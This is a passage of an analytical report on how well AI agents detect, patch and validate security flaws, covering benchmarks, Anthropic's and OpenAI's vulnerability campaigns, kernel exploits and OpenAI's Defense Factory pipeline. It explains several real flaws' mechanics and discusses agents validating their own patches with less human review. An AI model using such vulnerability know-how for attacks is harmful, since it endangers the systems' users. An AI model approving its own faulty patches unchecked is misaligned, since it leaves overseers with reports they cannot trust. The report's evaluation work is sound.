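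Ottenheimer calls the report disinformation, but most of his evidence comes from defects disclosed in the report itself. He has a stronger case when he objects that the abstract and the blog post omit them. He also notes that the study has no human comparison group. The kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail was defective, so a human success rate on such flaws could be well below 100%.

Other critics question the overall quality of the research. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists arithmetic errors, missing references to earlier work and a "peer review" that consisted of comments from three people in the industry. The study's paper and 1Password's blog post also give conflicting accounts of the starting hypothesis. The paper says the researchers expected more than 30% of patches to fail or add a flaw, while the blog post says they expected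 more than 67% to succeed.

Trail of Bits has also called the benchmark misleading, but it has a stake in the matter. According to Hussain, who used to work there, the firm was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet and the most recent former employer of all three authors. The paper criticises two patches from that project. Bressers (2026), however, praises the paper's scientific approach in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, an interview with one of the authors.

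1Password revised its blog post on 26 October to say that the researchers' limits, such as default settings and cost caps, may have held the patching tools back, and to propose a study of stronger verification. The revised post does not address the complaint about grading. But the company has released all 6,480 patches and its software, so anyone who distrusts the grades can redo them.

### From a full advisory to no hint at all

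A much smaller experiment isolates the effect of information more cleanly. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, built a benchmark called CVE-Bench from 20 published vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects, with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.8. (An earlier benchmark of the same name measures whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, so scores on the two are not comparable.) Five models tried each flaw under three conditions:

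- Advisory: the agent reads the full public notice about the flaw.
- Diagnose: the agent learns what an attacker can do, but not where the flaw is.
- Locate: the agent learns the file and function, with at most a hint of what is wrong.

Hidden security tests, together with the project's existing tests, then decided whether the flaw was fixed.

| Model | Advisory (of 20) | Diagnose (of 20) | Locate (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
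|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 (50%) |
| OpenAI gpt-5.4-nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 (48%) |
| OpenAI gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 (43%) |
| Poolside laguna-xs.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 (33%) |
| Poolside laguna-m.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 (32%) |

Taken together, the models fixed 49% of the flaws when given the advisory, 39% when given only a description of the attack, and 36% when given only the location. For any single model, the differences are too small to rule out chance.

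These are corrected figures. Many maintainers had published no tests with their fixes, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the hidden tests. On 28 May he reported that five of these tests rejected valid patches that fixed the flaw differently. After he corrected the tests, every model's score rose by three to seven percentage points, and the OpenAI models' lead over Poolside's became statistically significant. This error had lowered the models' scores, unlike the known grading errors in the Off-by-1 Labs study.

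The agents had at most 20 turns and no general command line. Gatti Pinheiro reports that gpt-5.5 and laguna-m.1 each finished 16 to 20 of their 60 runs without editing anything. So gpt-5.5 changed the code in 40 to 44 runs and fixed the flaw in 30 of those, or roughly 70%. An unsupervised agent that gives up does little harm, because the flaw stays listed as open.

A wrong patch is worse when the agent is confident in it. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, had a flaw in its protection against malicious websites that send requests through a logged-in user's browser. The model gpt-5.4-mini noticed that the protection exempted too many kinds of request, but it removed one exemption and left the one that attackers could use. All of the project's existing tests passed, so the agent had no sign that the patch was incomplete.

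Endor Labs, a software security company, gives agents no information about the flaw. It assigns them ordinary work on code that maintainers once changed to fix a vulnerability, and the only relevant instruction is to follow good security practice. The company has tested much newer models than those in the other experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of the tasks, and on 37.4% it also passed the hidden tests from the original security fix. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 82.1% and 34.1%. Less than half of each model's working code was therefore also secure by this measure. The agents might have found more vulnerabilities if Endor Labs had asked them for a security review.

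### Why the rates differ

| Experiment | Agent | What it received | Who or what judged the patch | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchBench*, on SEC-bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | Crash report and crashing input | Replay of the known crash | 97.3% |
| Team Atlanta | Best of ten combinations | Crash log and crashing input | Human reviewers | about 71% |
| Northwestern | Newest of three Claude models | A known bug | Maintainers' tests | about 61% |
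| CVE-Bench | gpt-5.5 | Full advisory | Hidden tests | 60% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | No mention of a flaw | Hidden tests | 37.4% |
| Off-by-1 Labs | ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Accurate information and guidance | The same two models | 31% |

Differences in grading probably explain most of the gap in scores between the top row and the next two. The Northwestern experiment supports this, because the same patches score about 90% when tested for whether they stop the crash and about 61% when tested for the maintainers' intended behaviour. Memorisation may also raise the SEC-bench score.

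The most likely explanation for the low rate at Off-by-1 Labs is its choice of flaws. Its known grading errors favoured the models, so they can't account for it. The researchers deliberately picked vulnerabilities with complicated fixes, while Gatti Pinheiro left out projects and fixes that would have been hard to handle, which left mostly compact patches. Off-by-1 Labs also defines success strictly. Counting patches that close the flaw but change other behaviour would raise its overall rate from 26.0% to 46.1%.

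The rates also depend on how much effort researchers allow. Team Atlanta's agents had three attempts and saw the errors from each. In the Off-by-1 Labs study, ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium effort and sometimes had only one try. Small practical details can matter as much as the model. In the Northwestern experiment, telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

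*BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities in 25 real systems, sets task difficulty by varying how much the agent is told about the flaw. Agents did better when they were told more. An agent that reviews its developer's code without an outside report starts with the least information.

### Repair and validation by an agent working alone

In all these experiments, agents wrote some correct patches without anyone choosing the approach or correcting a draft, although some prompts suggested a fix. The second part of the three-part test, fixing the flaw, is therefore within reach of current models for many flaws, and probably for some critical ones. Three of the six Off-by-1 Labs flaws score 9.8 or more, but the success rate varied considerably between flaws, so the 26.0% average isn't a reliable estimate for the critical ones. All the code belonged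 to other organisations.

Most of the agents were also given a description of the flaw or a crash that somebody else had found. An agent that discovers a flaw by itself has to rely on its own diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can spoil the patch even if the agent is a capable programmer. Such an agent is in much the same position as the Off-by-1 Labs models with misleading prompts, which produced clean fixes half as often as they did with accurate prompts.

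Validation is much further from being solved. If a developer's agent does as well as Team Atlanta's best, and a fifth of the patches that pass its automatic checks are wrong, the probability that ten such patches are all correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In feedback that 1Password published, Anthropic advised checking patches by running the code instead of only reading it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers at current model capabilities.

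There is some evidence that agents can be better at judging patches than their own patches suggest. *Suspected Until Inspected*, a November 2026 paper on missing or faulty permission checks in web applications, tested agents on flaws like the invented scheduler's missing login. It took real fixes and altered each one so that it still looked like a fix but no longer restricted access. Claude Code flagged 27 of the 31 altered fixes and Codex CLI flagged 30. The agents also had to accept the real fixes. Claude Code judged both versions correctly in 24 pairs and Codex CLI in 23, which means Codex CLI objected to the real fix in seven of the pairs where it caught the altered one.

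If Claude Code judged a developer's patches equally well, and a fifth of them were wrong, about 4% of the patches it approved would be wrong. For Codex CLI the figure would be about 1%. The agents would also reject up to a quarter of the good patches, which an agent could rewrite and resubmit. However, with one miss in only 31 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The agents were also judging changes that someone else had made, and Cuadron and Gupta found that several models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models.

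## Campaigns on other people's software

In most of the patching experiments, someone else had found the flaw before the agent started work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had their models search widely used open-source software for flaws that nobody had pointed out to them, and these campaigns are the best public evidence on detection. They are weaker evidence on fixing and verification, because the software's maintainers produced the fixes in Anthropic's campaign and people reviewed every patch in OpenAI's largest run.

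### How Mythos Preview searched

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a harness far simpler than those in the AI Cyber Challenge:

1. A container, which is a sealed-off environment without internet access, holds the project's source code and a running copy of the program.
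2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5.
3. The harness starts many copies of Claude Code and gives each a different file to concentrate on, beginning with the highest rated. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability in the program.
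4. Each agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It ends with a bug report and a proof of concept, or with the conclusion that there is no bug.
5. A final agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes flaws that would affect almost nobody.

Carlini and colleagues report that, for almost all the flaws, people did nothing after writing the first prompt. That comes close to the standard for unaided detection. The agents couldn't look up advisories, the prompt contained no hint, and the model decided which files to search first. But people chose the projects, and they focused on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm these with almost no mistakes.

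The researchers argue that a model can't have remembered a zero-day from its training. It can't have read a published fix, but it could have read an old bug report that the maintainers never acted on. Anthropic has since learned that people had already reported some of the real bugs its models found. The models may still have found those bugs independently, as OpenAI's agents may have done with Linux flaws already known to others.

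Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### Old flaws in heavily tested code

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug is in the code for TCP, the protocol that lets two computers confirm which pieces of data have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the data it has sent that the other computer hasn't confirmed. When a confirmation came in, the kernel checked that the end of the confirmed range was plausible but didn't check the start.

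This mistake was harmless by itself. But because of a second mistake, the kernel wrote to a list entry that no longer existed if one confirmation both removed the only gap and added a new one. For that to happen, the start of the range had to be below one number and above a larger one. Ordinary numbers can't meet both conditions, but TCP's numbers wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum. If the start is far enough outside the normal range, both comparisons come out true and the kernel crashes. To find the flaw, the model had to combine the wraparound with two mistakes, neither of which looks dangerous alone.

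Anthropic ran the harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The TCP flaw was the most serious one these runs found. An attacker can use it only to crash machines, so it would score 7.5 under CVSS version 3.1 with scope unchanged. The search therefore apparently found no critical flaws, and nobody can tell whether OpenBSD has none or the model missed them.

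The same applies to a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame with a 32-bit counter but stores the numbers in a table of 16-bit entries. It also reserves one value in that table to mean "no section". If a frame has enough sections, one of them gets the reserved value, and FFmpeg then writes outside its memory. Fuzzers had fed the library millions of files without exposing this flaw. Carlini and colleagues say it isn't critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more than cause a crash. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

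Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. A malicious customer could use it to write into the monitor's memory, but the model failed to turn this into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues did not name the program because its makers hadn't yet patched it. Anthropic has since published an entry, rated high, that fits the description. It is for Firecracker, a monitor written mostly in the memory-safe language Rust.

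The model did much better against the file-sharing server in FreeBSD, another operating system. It wrote an exploit that lets a remote attacker take full control without logging in. Under CVSS version 3.1, a vulnerability like that scores 9.8 if the attack is easy to carry out and 8.1 if it is difficult. Anthropic's public entry lists it as high rather than critical, so whoever set the rating apparently saw some obstacle for the attacker.

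### The 198 severity ratings

Carlini and colleagues claimed that the model had identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity flaws, but they could describe very few of them because over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

To support the larger number, Anthropic cited a sample of 198 of the model's reports that expert contractors had reviewed. The contractors chose exactly the same severity level as the model in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. If these rates held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more rated high.

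The sample of 198 was not drawn at random. If it had been, it would be large enough for this, because chance alone would leave the true rate of agreement between about 84% and 93%. But Anthropic's practice was to triage the bugs itself and then send its contractors the most severe ones. The easiest cases to agree on may also have reached the contractors first. And if they saw the model's rating before choosing their own, they may have chosen ratings closer to it.

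Six weeks later, a larger sample gave a lower figure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical:

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
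| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a valid vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

The model had rated all these findings high or critical, so the reviewers can have agreed with its exact rating on at most 62% of them, or 69% of the real ones. Both figures are below the 89% from April, so the objection to extrapolating from that result was justified, even though the two samples aren't perfectly comparable. The earlier sample may have included flaws that the model rated lower, and the later search covered many more projects.

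Most of the errors concerned severity. About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, but it overstated the danger of many. Anthropic took this into account in May by applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, which gives nearly 3,900. This estimate is more careful than April's, but it still assumes that the unreviewed flaws are like the reviewed ones. It also doesn't separate critical flaws from high ones, so it can't show how many would pass the 9.0 threshold.

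### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard showing what happens to the findings. It covers all severity levels and includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
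| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms have confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they have reviewed only about one in six. They also counted flaws as real if somebody had already reported them or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

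Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, so the campaign looks much smaller by that measure. The low patch rate is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low count in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported high- and critical-severity flaws. Many reports were recent, and the company had probably missed some patches because maintainers released them without an advisory. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

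The pressure has also changed the human checks. In April, contractors were validating every report by hand before Anthropic sent it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company might eventually have to relax this requirement and would say so publicly if it did. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Some maintainers had requested this. According to the dashboard, these reports may contain false positives. A person still decides whether each finding is real, but that person is now often the maintainer.

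The dashboard also has a ledger of 7,349 cryptographic hashes, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger resembles the sealed verdicts that a trial of self-validation would need, but it doesn't cover patches. It also leaves out most of the candidates, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how often the models raise false alarms. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash.

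Once Anthropic has sent a report, the report's ledger entry shows the model's severity rating next to the outside firm's. Outsiders will therefore be able to measure agreement between the two on thousands of findings, which is a better test than the 198 findings.

### Critical flaws found by the models

About 95 CVE records from the campaign are public, and ten of them have a critical rating. Two of the ten belong to the same finding, which leaves nine separate flaws:

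| Software | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Rocket.Chat, a team messaging service | Anyone can bypass the login and become an administrator (CVSS 9.8) |
| Ghost, a publishing platform | Anyone can read arbitrary data from the database (CVSS 9.1) |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | An attacker can forge the certificates that identify websites |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | The program frees memory that still belongs to another part of the software |
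| Twig, a template tool for the PHP language | Text in a template can run as code |
| Asterisk, a telephone server | A message can overflow a buffer |
| FreeRDP, a remote desktop program (three flaws) | Data can overflow a buffer |

Only the entries for Rocket.Chat and Ghost include a CVSS score, and neither names the CVSS version. Ghost's flaw scored 9.1, while Heartbleed, which only let attackers read data, scored 7.5. Whoever scored Ghost's flaw must therefore have counted some further damage, and a full vector string would show what kind.

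Rocket.Chat's flaw is the closest real counterpart to the missing login check in the invented scheduler. No sanitizer would have detected it, so the agent had to understand who was supposed to have access. The wolfSSL flaw is similar in that the library accepted a signature it should have rejected. Anthropic says billions of devices use wolfSSL. The model also built an exploit for this flaw, which the maintainers have patched.

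These cases are good evidence that current models can find critical flaws in other people's code. They are weaker evidence that models can do this unaided, because the public entries don't include the prompts or logs. Outside firms and maintainers decided which reported flaws were real and produced the fixes, so none of the nine cases shows that a model can validate or repair a critical flaw.

Whether a flaw is rated critical can depend on who rates it, as with another OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2025-15467. AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, reported the flaw, and the OpenSSL project disclosed it in January 2026. OpenSSL copied a value from certain encrypted messages into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, much as the scheduler does with job names. An attacker needs no valid key to exploit the flaw. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability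 Database, scored it 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the OpenSSL project rated it high, one level below its maximum.

The two ratings measure different things. The CVSS score is based on the worst case, which here is a program that accepts such messages from strangers over the network and lets the overflow run the attacker's code. OpenSSL's own four-level scale takes account of how common the affected configurations are and how likely an attack is to succeed. Many programs that use OpenSSL never read this type of message, and modern compilers and operating systems make such overflows harder to exploit. AISLE's discovery counts as critical by the 9.0 threshold, but OpenSSL's developers, who know the code best, did not call it critical.

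### OpenAI's Linux run, stage by stage

OpenAI's agents went a step further than Anthropic's and wrote a patch for every flaw in the final count. The company ran them on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 and published its account on 4 November. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the amount of code they audited, and Help Net Security the results of the later stages:

| Stage | What happened | Result |
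|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Agents picked out security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines |
| Analysis | Agents searched that code for flaws for 12 hours | 2,308 candidates |
| Reproduction | Agents tried for 30 hours to trigger each candidate on isolated virtual machines | 1,724 reproduced |
| Exploitation | Agents attacked machines with a normal distribution's protections switched on | 1,169 root exploits and 291 information leaks |
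| Grouping | OpenAI combined exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws that give root |
| Patching | Agents wrote fixes | Patches for the 948 flaws |
| Review | Security researchers check each exploit, patch and severity rating | Hundreds of reports and patches sent so far |

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of the 584 candidates the agents couldn't reproduce apparently came from incorrect analysis by the model. If so, many of the others may be real flaws that are hard to trigger.

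The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The newer run found almost six times as many at less than half the cost per flaw. TechRadar says OpenAI's report reads like guerrilla marketing for an unreleased model, which the report never names. OpenAI has an obvious commercial motive, but it would have trouble inflating the results by much for long, because the kernel's maintainers can check the individual reports.

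A smaller run used an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's competition for attacks on a hardened kernel. The agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours at a cost of $32,936. OpenAI compared this with the 26 confirmed zero-day exploits of this type that the competition had accepted so far in 2026, but its own 21 had not been accepted at that point.

Local attacks like these usually score below 9.0, so the run is very strong evidence that a model can find difficult flaws in enormous codebases, but weak evidence that it can find critical ones. The low scores may be misleading, though. OpenAI's researchers warn that anyone who gives a well-resourced attacker an ordinary account on an unpatched system should assume that the attacker has root.

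In the early run, 20 of 200 claimed root exploits had used the wrong flaw. If the same share of the 1,169 final exploits had been wrong, OpenAI would have credited about 117 of them to the wrong flaw, and the agents might then have patched code that the exploits never touched. People discovered the problem, but OpenAI then added an independent check to catch it in later runs, and a developer could add similar checks for other recurring mistakes.

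### How good the Linux patches are

For the patches, OpenAI gives the model the relevant source code and asks it to follow good practice. According to the description TechRadar quotes, this includes running static checks, which examine the code without executing it, and matching the style of the surrounding code. The model also has to look for variants of the flaw, so that the patch is complete. An agent that had followed this last instruction with the scheduler would have searched for other requests that copy a job name, and would probably have found the unprotected rename request.

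OpenAI also has a working exploit for every flaw and could rerun it on the patched kernel, but patches that pass such a test are often still wrong. If the Linux patches were as reliable as those of Team Atlanta's best agents, about 190 of the 948 would be faulty. The number could be lower because the model is newer and its prompt is more careful. It could also be higher because kernel code is hard to fix, and the maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail was itself faulty.

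The best test would be how many of OpenAI's patches the maintainers accept without changes, which the early figures don't show. After ten days, maintainers had patched 61 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43. But other people were reporting kernel flaws in the same weeks, so many of those fixes probably came from somebody else.

The maintainers have little time to act as graders. The Linux kernel is approaching a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and its maintainers describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers cited by ENTER.CO. A wrong patch takes up time that a maintainer would otherwise spend on another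 flaw.

### When several people find the same flaw

The large number of reports also makes it harder to tell who found a flaw first. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes one such case in May, involving Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that gives ordinary users root access. The researcher who discovered it had agreed with the Linux security team to keep it secret until 12 May. On 7 May another developer, Trevor, who didn't know about the agreement, published a closely related attack, and the flaw became public before all the patches were ready.

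Trevor had read a change in the kernel's public version history and worked out, without AI, which flaw it concerned. A coding agent that did this would fail the detection part of the test, because a published change counts as outside help even if its description never mentions security.

For the Patch the Planet project, OpenAI and Trail of Bits built a system that reads old CVE records, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and searches other code for the same pattern. Agents then judge the results and remove duplicates, and engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand. Trail of Bits found models especially good at this kind of search. Whether it counts as unaided detection depends on how closely the new flaw resembles the old one. An agent that reads a record about a web server and then finds a missing login check in a job scheduler has applied general knowledge. But if the record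 describes one function in the scheduler and the agent finds the same mistake in the next function, the agent got much of what it needed from the record.

Parallel discovery may change how maintainers treat these reports. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, told other developers in April that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Greg Dahlman, another developer, argued that models have greatly reduced the effort needed to find and report flaws, but have not reduced the effort or time needed to patch them as much. If he is right, there is a stronger case for letting agents repair and validate flaws by themselves, but also more temptation to do so before they are reliable.

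### CodeMender and the human reviewer

Google designed its agent CodeMender mainly to repair security flaws. When Google DeepMind announced it in October 2025, the agent had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. It can fix a newly reported flaw or rewrite existing code to make a class of flaws harder to exploit. In the image library libwebp, for example, it added annotations that make the compiler insert length checks.

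CodeMender has more ways to check a patch than most of the agents in the experiments. It can fuzz the patched program and compare its behaviour with the original's. It can also use a solver, a program that determines whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions. A separate agent compares the old and new code for unintended changes. If it finds one, CodeMender tries to correct the patch.

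These tools address the most common faults in Team Atlanta's experiment, where patches closed the flaw but changed the program's normal behaviour. Comparing behaviour can catch such changes even if nobody has written a test for them. But it can't show which changes are right, because a patch has to change how the program handles the attacker's input, and the comparison doesn't establish which other inputs that change should affect.

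Even with these checks, Google had researchers review every patch before sending it to the maintainers. The 72 accepted fixes are the work of both the agent and its reviewers, so they don't measure how well the agent validates its own patches.

### From public code to private code

A model developer's private systems differ from these targets in ways that affect each part of the test. Models have probably been trained on the Linux and OpenSSL code and decades of discussion about it, but their training data may include nothing about an internal job scheduler. However, experts and fuzzers have been removing the easy flaws from popular open-source software for years, while an internal service may never have had a thorough security review. Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited projects partly because the remaining flaws are hard to find. A search of neglected private code could well find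 more flaws per dollar, and more severe ones.

There is some evidence that detection carries over. About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview on software they build or maintain, and according to Anthropic, most found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considers the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. These are the partners' own counts, and Anthropic published them to promote the programme, but the partners had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in their products.

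The type of flaw may matter more than whether the code is public. A sanitizer could automatically check for most of the memory errors in these campaigns. Many internal services use languages that prevent most memory errors, and their worst flaws are likely to resemble Rocket.Chat's login bypass. An agent can demonstrate such a flaw by logging in without a password, but to validate the repair, it has to know everyone who should have access. In a private system, that information may exist only in a configuration file or an engineer's memory.

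The agent also needs a working copy of the system. Anthropic could put a whole open-source project in one container, but a training cluster consists of many programs that depend on one another. Some flaws appear only in how a company has connected these programs. An agent would miss such flaws if it saw only the source code, but with access to the live cluster it could cause damage.

A company should be able to repair its own code faster, since it can merge a patch without waiting for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date, maintainers had patched only 75 of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported in the open-source campaign, although the two counts cover different severities. Anthropic says the customers were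 faster mainly because they were fixing their own code.

That speed comes with weaker validation. When a model's patch for Linux is wrong, OpenAI's researchers, the kernel's maintainers and the public all have a chance to notice, but a private patch is checked only by the company's own reviewers, or by nobody if the agent replaces them. Private code also lacks the protection of parallel discovery. If an agent wrongly records a flaw in the Linux kernel as closed, somebody outside may soon rediscover it, but the first outsider to find the same mistake in a private scheduler would probably be an attacker.

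AI developers also use some of this public code in their own infrastructure. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scanned support much of its infrastructure, and it has committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future. A critical flaw that Claude finds in such a package is therefore also a flaw in Anthropic's systems if the company runs the affected version in a way that exposes the flaw to attackers. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to trust Claude's assessment of the patch for its own copy.

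## Developers running their models on their own systems

OpenAI says its security agent found a critical flaw in OpenAI's own systems. This would meet the first part of the three-part test, but OpenAI describes the case in one sentence of a product announcement.

### A critical flaw inside OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the agent's release to customers as Codex Security. During early internal use, the agent had found "a critical cross-tenant authentication vulnerability" and many other issues, which the company's security team patched within hours. Tenants are customers who share a service but must not see one another's data, so such a flaw may let one customer act as another.

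OpenAI gave no CVSS score, and the description could fit a score above or below 9.0, where the "critical" range begins. Suppose an attacker with an ordinary account could read and change other customers' data but not stop the service. Under CVSS version 3.1, that flaw scores 8.1 if scope is unchanged. If the scorer decides the attack crosses a security boundary between customers, scope changes and the score rises to 9.6. "Critical" may instead be the agent's own rating or a level on an internal scale.

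The agent's design makes it plausible that it found the flaw without a tip. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier version of the agent, which had run on the company's internal code for several months before OpenAI announced it in 2025. Aardvark reads a whole repository and writes a threat model, a description of what the system has to protect and from whom. It checks each new code change against the threat model, searches the repository's history for older flaws, and uses a sandbox to try to trigger any it finds. None of this requires anyone to suspect a particular flaw first. But users of Codex Security can edit the threat model, and an engineer who already suspected a problem with customers' logins could have added that suspicion to it. Checking whether anyone did would require the agent's prompts and logs, which the announcement doesn't include.

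It is also unclear who wrote the fix. Aardvark attached a Codex-written patch to each finding for a person to review, and the security team may have approved such a patch or written its own. Either way, people decided on the fix. OpenAI doesn't say how anyone checked that it stopped one customer from acting as another.

We also don't know how many flaws the agent missed. Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, but descriptions of the known ones may have been in the model's training data, and there is no list of flaws in OpenAI's live code to check its findings against. The company's agents don't find every flaw first. Outside researchers reported a critical one in Codex itself, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*.

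A better-documented example comes from the open-source projects that OpenAI relies on, which it also scans with Codex Security. OpenAI's list of discoveries includes CVE-2025-15467, the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE reported and NIST scored 9.8. OpenAI very likely runs OpenSSL somewhere in its systems, so this may be a critical flaw in its own infrastructure. But OpenSSL's maintainers decided how to fix it, and the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's agent found it before anyone else reported it.

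### The Defense Factory, step by step

OpenAI has since built a much larger process around its models. During 2026 it brought its security, product and research teams together for a company-wide security sprint, and then began turning the work into a permanent operation that it calls the Defense Factory. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a loop of five steps:

1. Inventory. Agents combine cloud records, deployment settings and lists of who owns each service, and link every exposed address to the code behind it.
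2. Discovery. Agents scan the code and look for routes an attacker could take through several systems. Their findings go into a single pool with existing vulnerability reports.
3. Dynamic validation. Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, which they discard after the run. A finding that rests only on reading the code doesn't count as validated.
4. Ownership assignment. Agents work out which team is responsible for the faulty code and send it the evidence. People handle the unclear cases.
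5. Verified remediation. Codex writes a patch and tests it against the running service, to check that the flaw is gone and that normal behaviour is intact. People review consequential changes and authorise the deployment, and a final check tests the fix where it is running.

The inventory can catch a mistake that an agent can't find by testing its own patch. If the invented scheduler listened at a third address that the agent never examined, an inventory built from cloud records could reveal it. The isolated copies also let agents test for errors that don't crash a program, such as missing login checks.

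The last step, checking fixes after deployment, is less settled than the others. OpenAI's overview says that deployed fixes get an independent retest and that people independently verify them, but OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes the retest as a "proposed custom integration" that follows human review. OpenAI therefore seems to have automated much of the work before deployment, while people still do at least part of the final check.

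### What OpenAI's figures leave open

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| People who took part in the sprint | more than 250 |
| Service areas covered | more than 100 |
| Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | 53 |
| Findings that duplicated others | 37% |
| Ownership assignments that were accepted | 90.6% |
| Findings reproduced at runtime | 19.5% |
| False positives after dynamic validation | 0.81% |
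| Remediation based on Codex | 100% |
| Fixes rolled back | 0.53% |

These figures describe people and models working together. According to India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*, the company assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the effort. We don't know how the engineers split their time among setting up environments, correcting the agents and reviewing patches, so their number doesn't show how much the models could have done alone. The number of service areas doesn't show how much code the agents examined, because an area may count as covered even if they examined only a small part of it.

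The 53 issues closed on the first day are weak evidence of unaided detection. Some teams worked on urgent problems while others were still gathering existing findings into a shared backlog, so engineers probably already knew about many of the 53. The 37% duplicate rate doesn't separate new flaws from known ones either, because a duplicate may repeat another agent's finding or an old bug ticket, and only the ticket would count as an outside report.

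Only 19.5% of findings reproduced at runtime, compared with 74.7% of the Linux candidates. A private service with many dependencies is probably harder to copy than a kernel. OpenAI's teams had to work through missing dependencies and configuration differences before they could tell whether a finding didn't reproduce or the test couldn't run. The other 80.5% may therefore include false alarms, real flaws that didn't reproduce in the copy of the service, and findings that nobody tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many of each there were, or whether the 19.5% is a share of all findings or only of those left after removing duplicates.

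The false-positive rate of 0.81% is impressive, and it must come from at least 123 validated findings, since one error among fewer would give a higher rate. But it covers only findings that passed validation, not the flaws that agents missed or wrongly discarded. A process can achieve a very low false-positive rate by rejecting every finding that is hard to reproduce.

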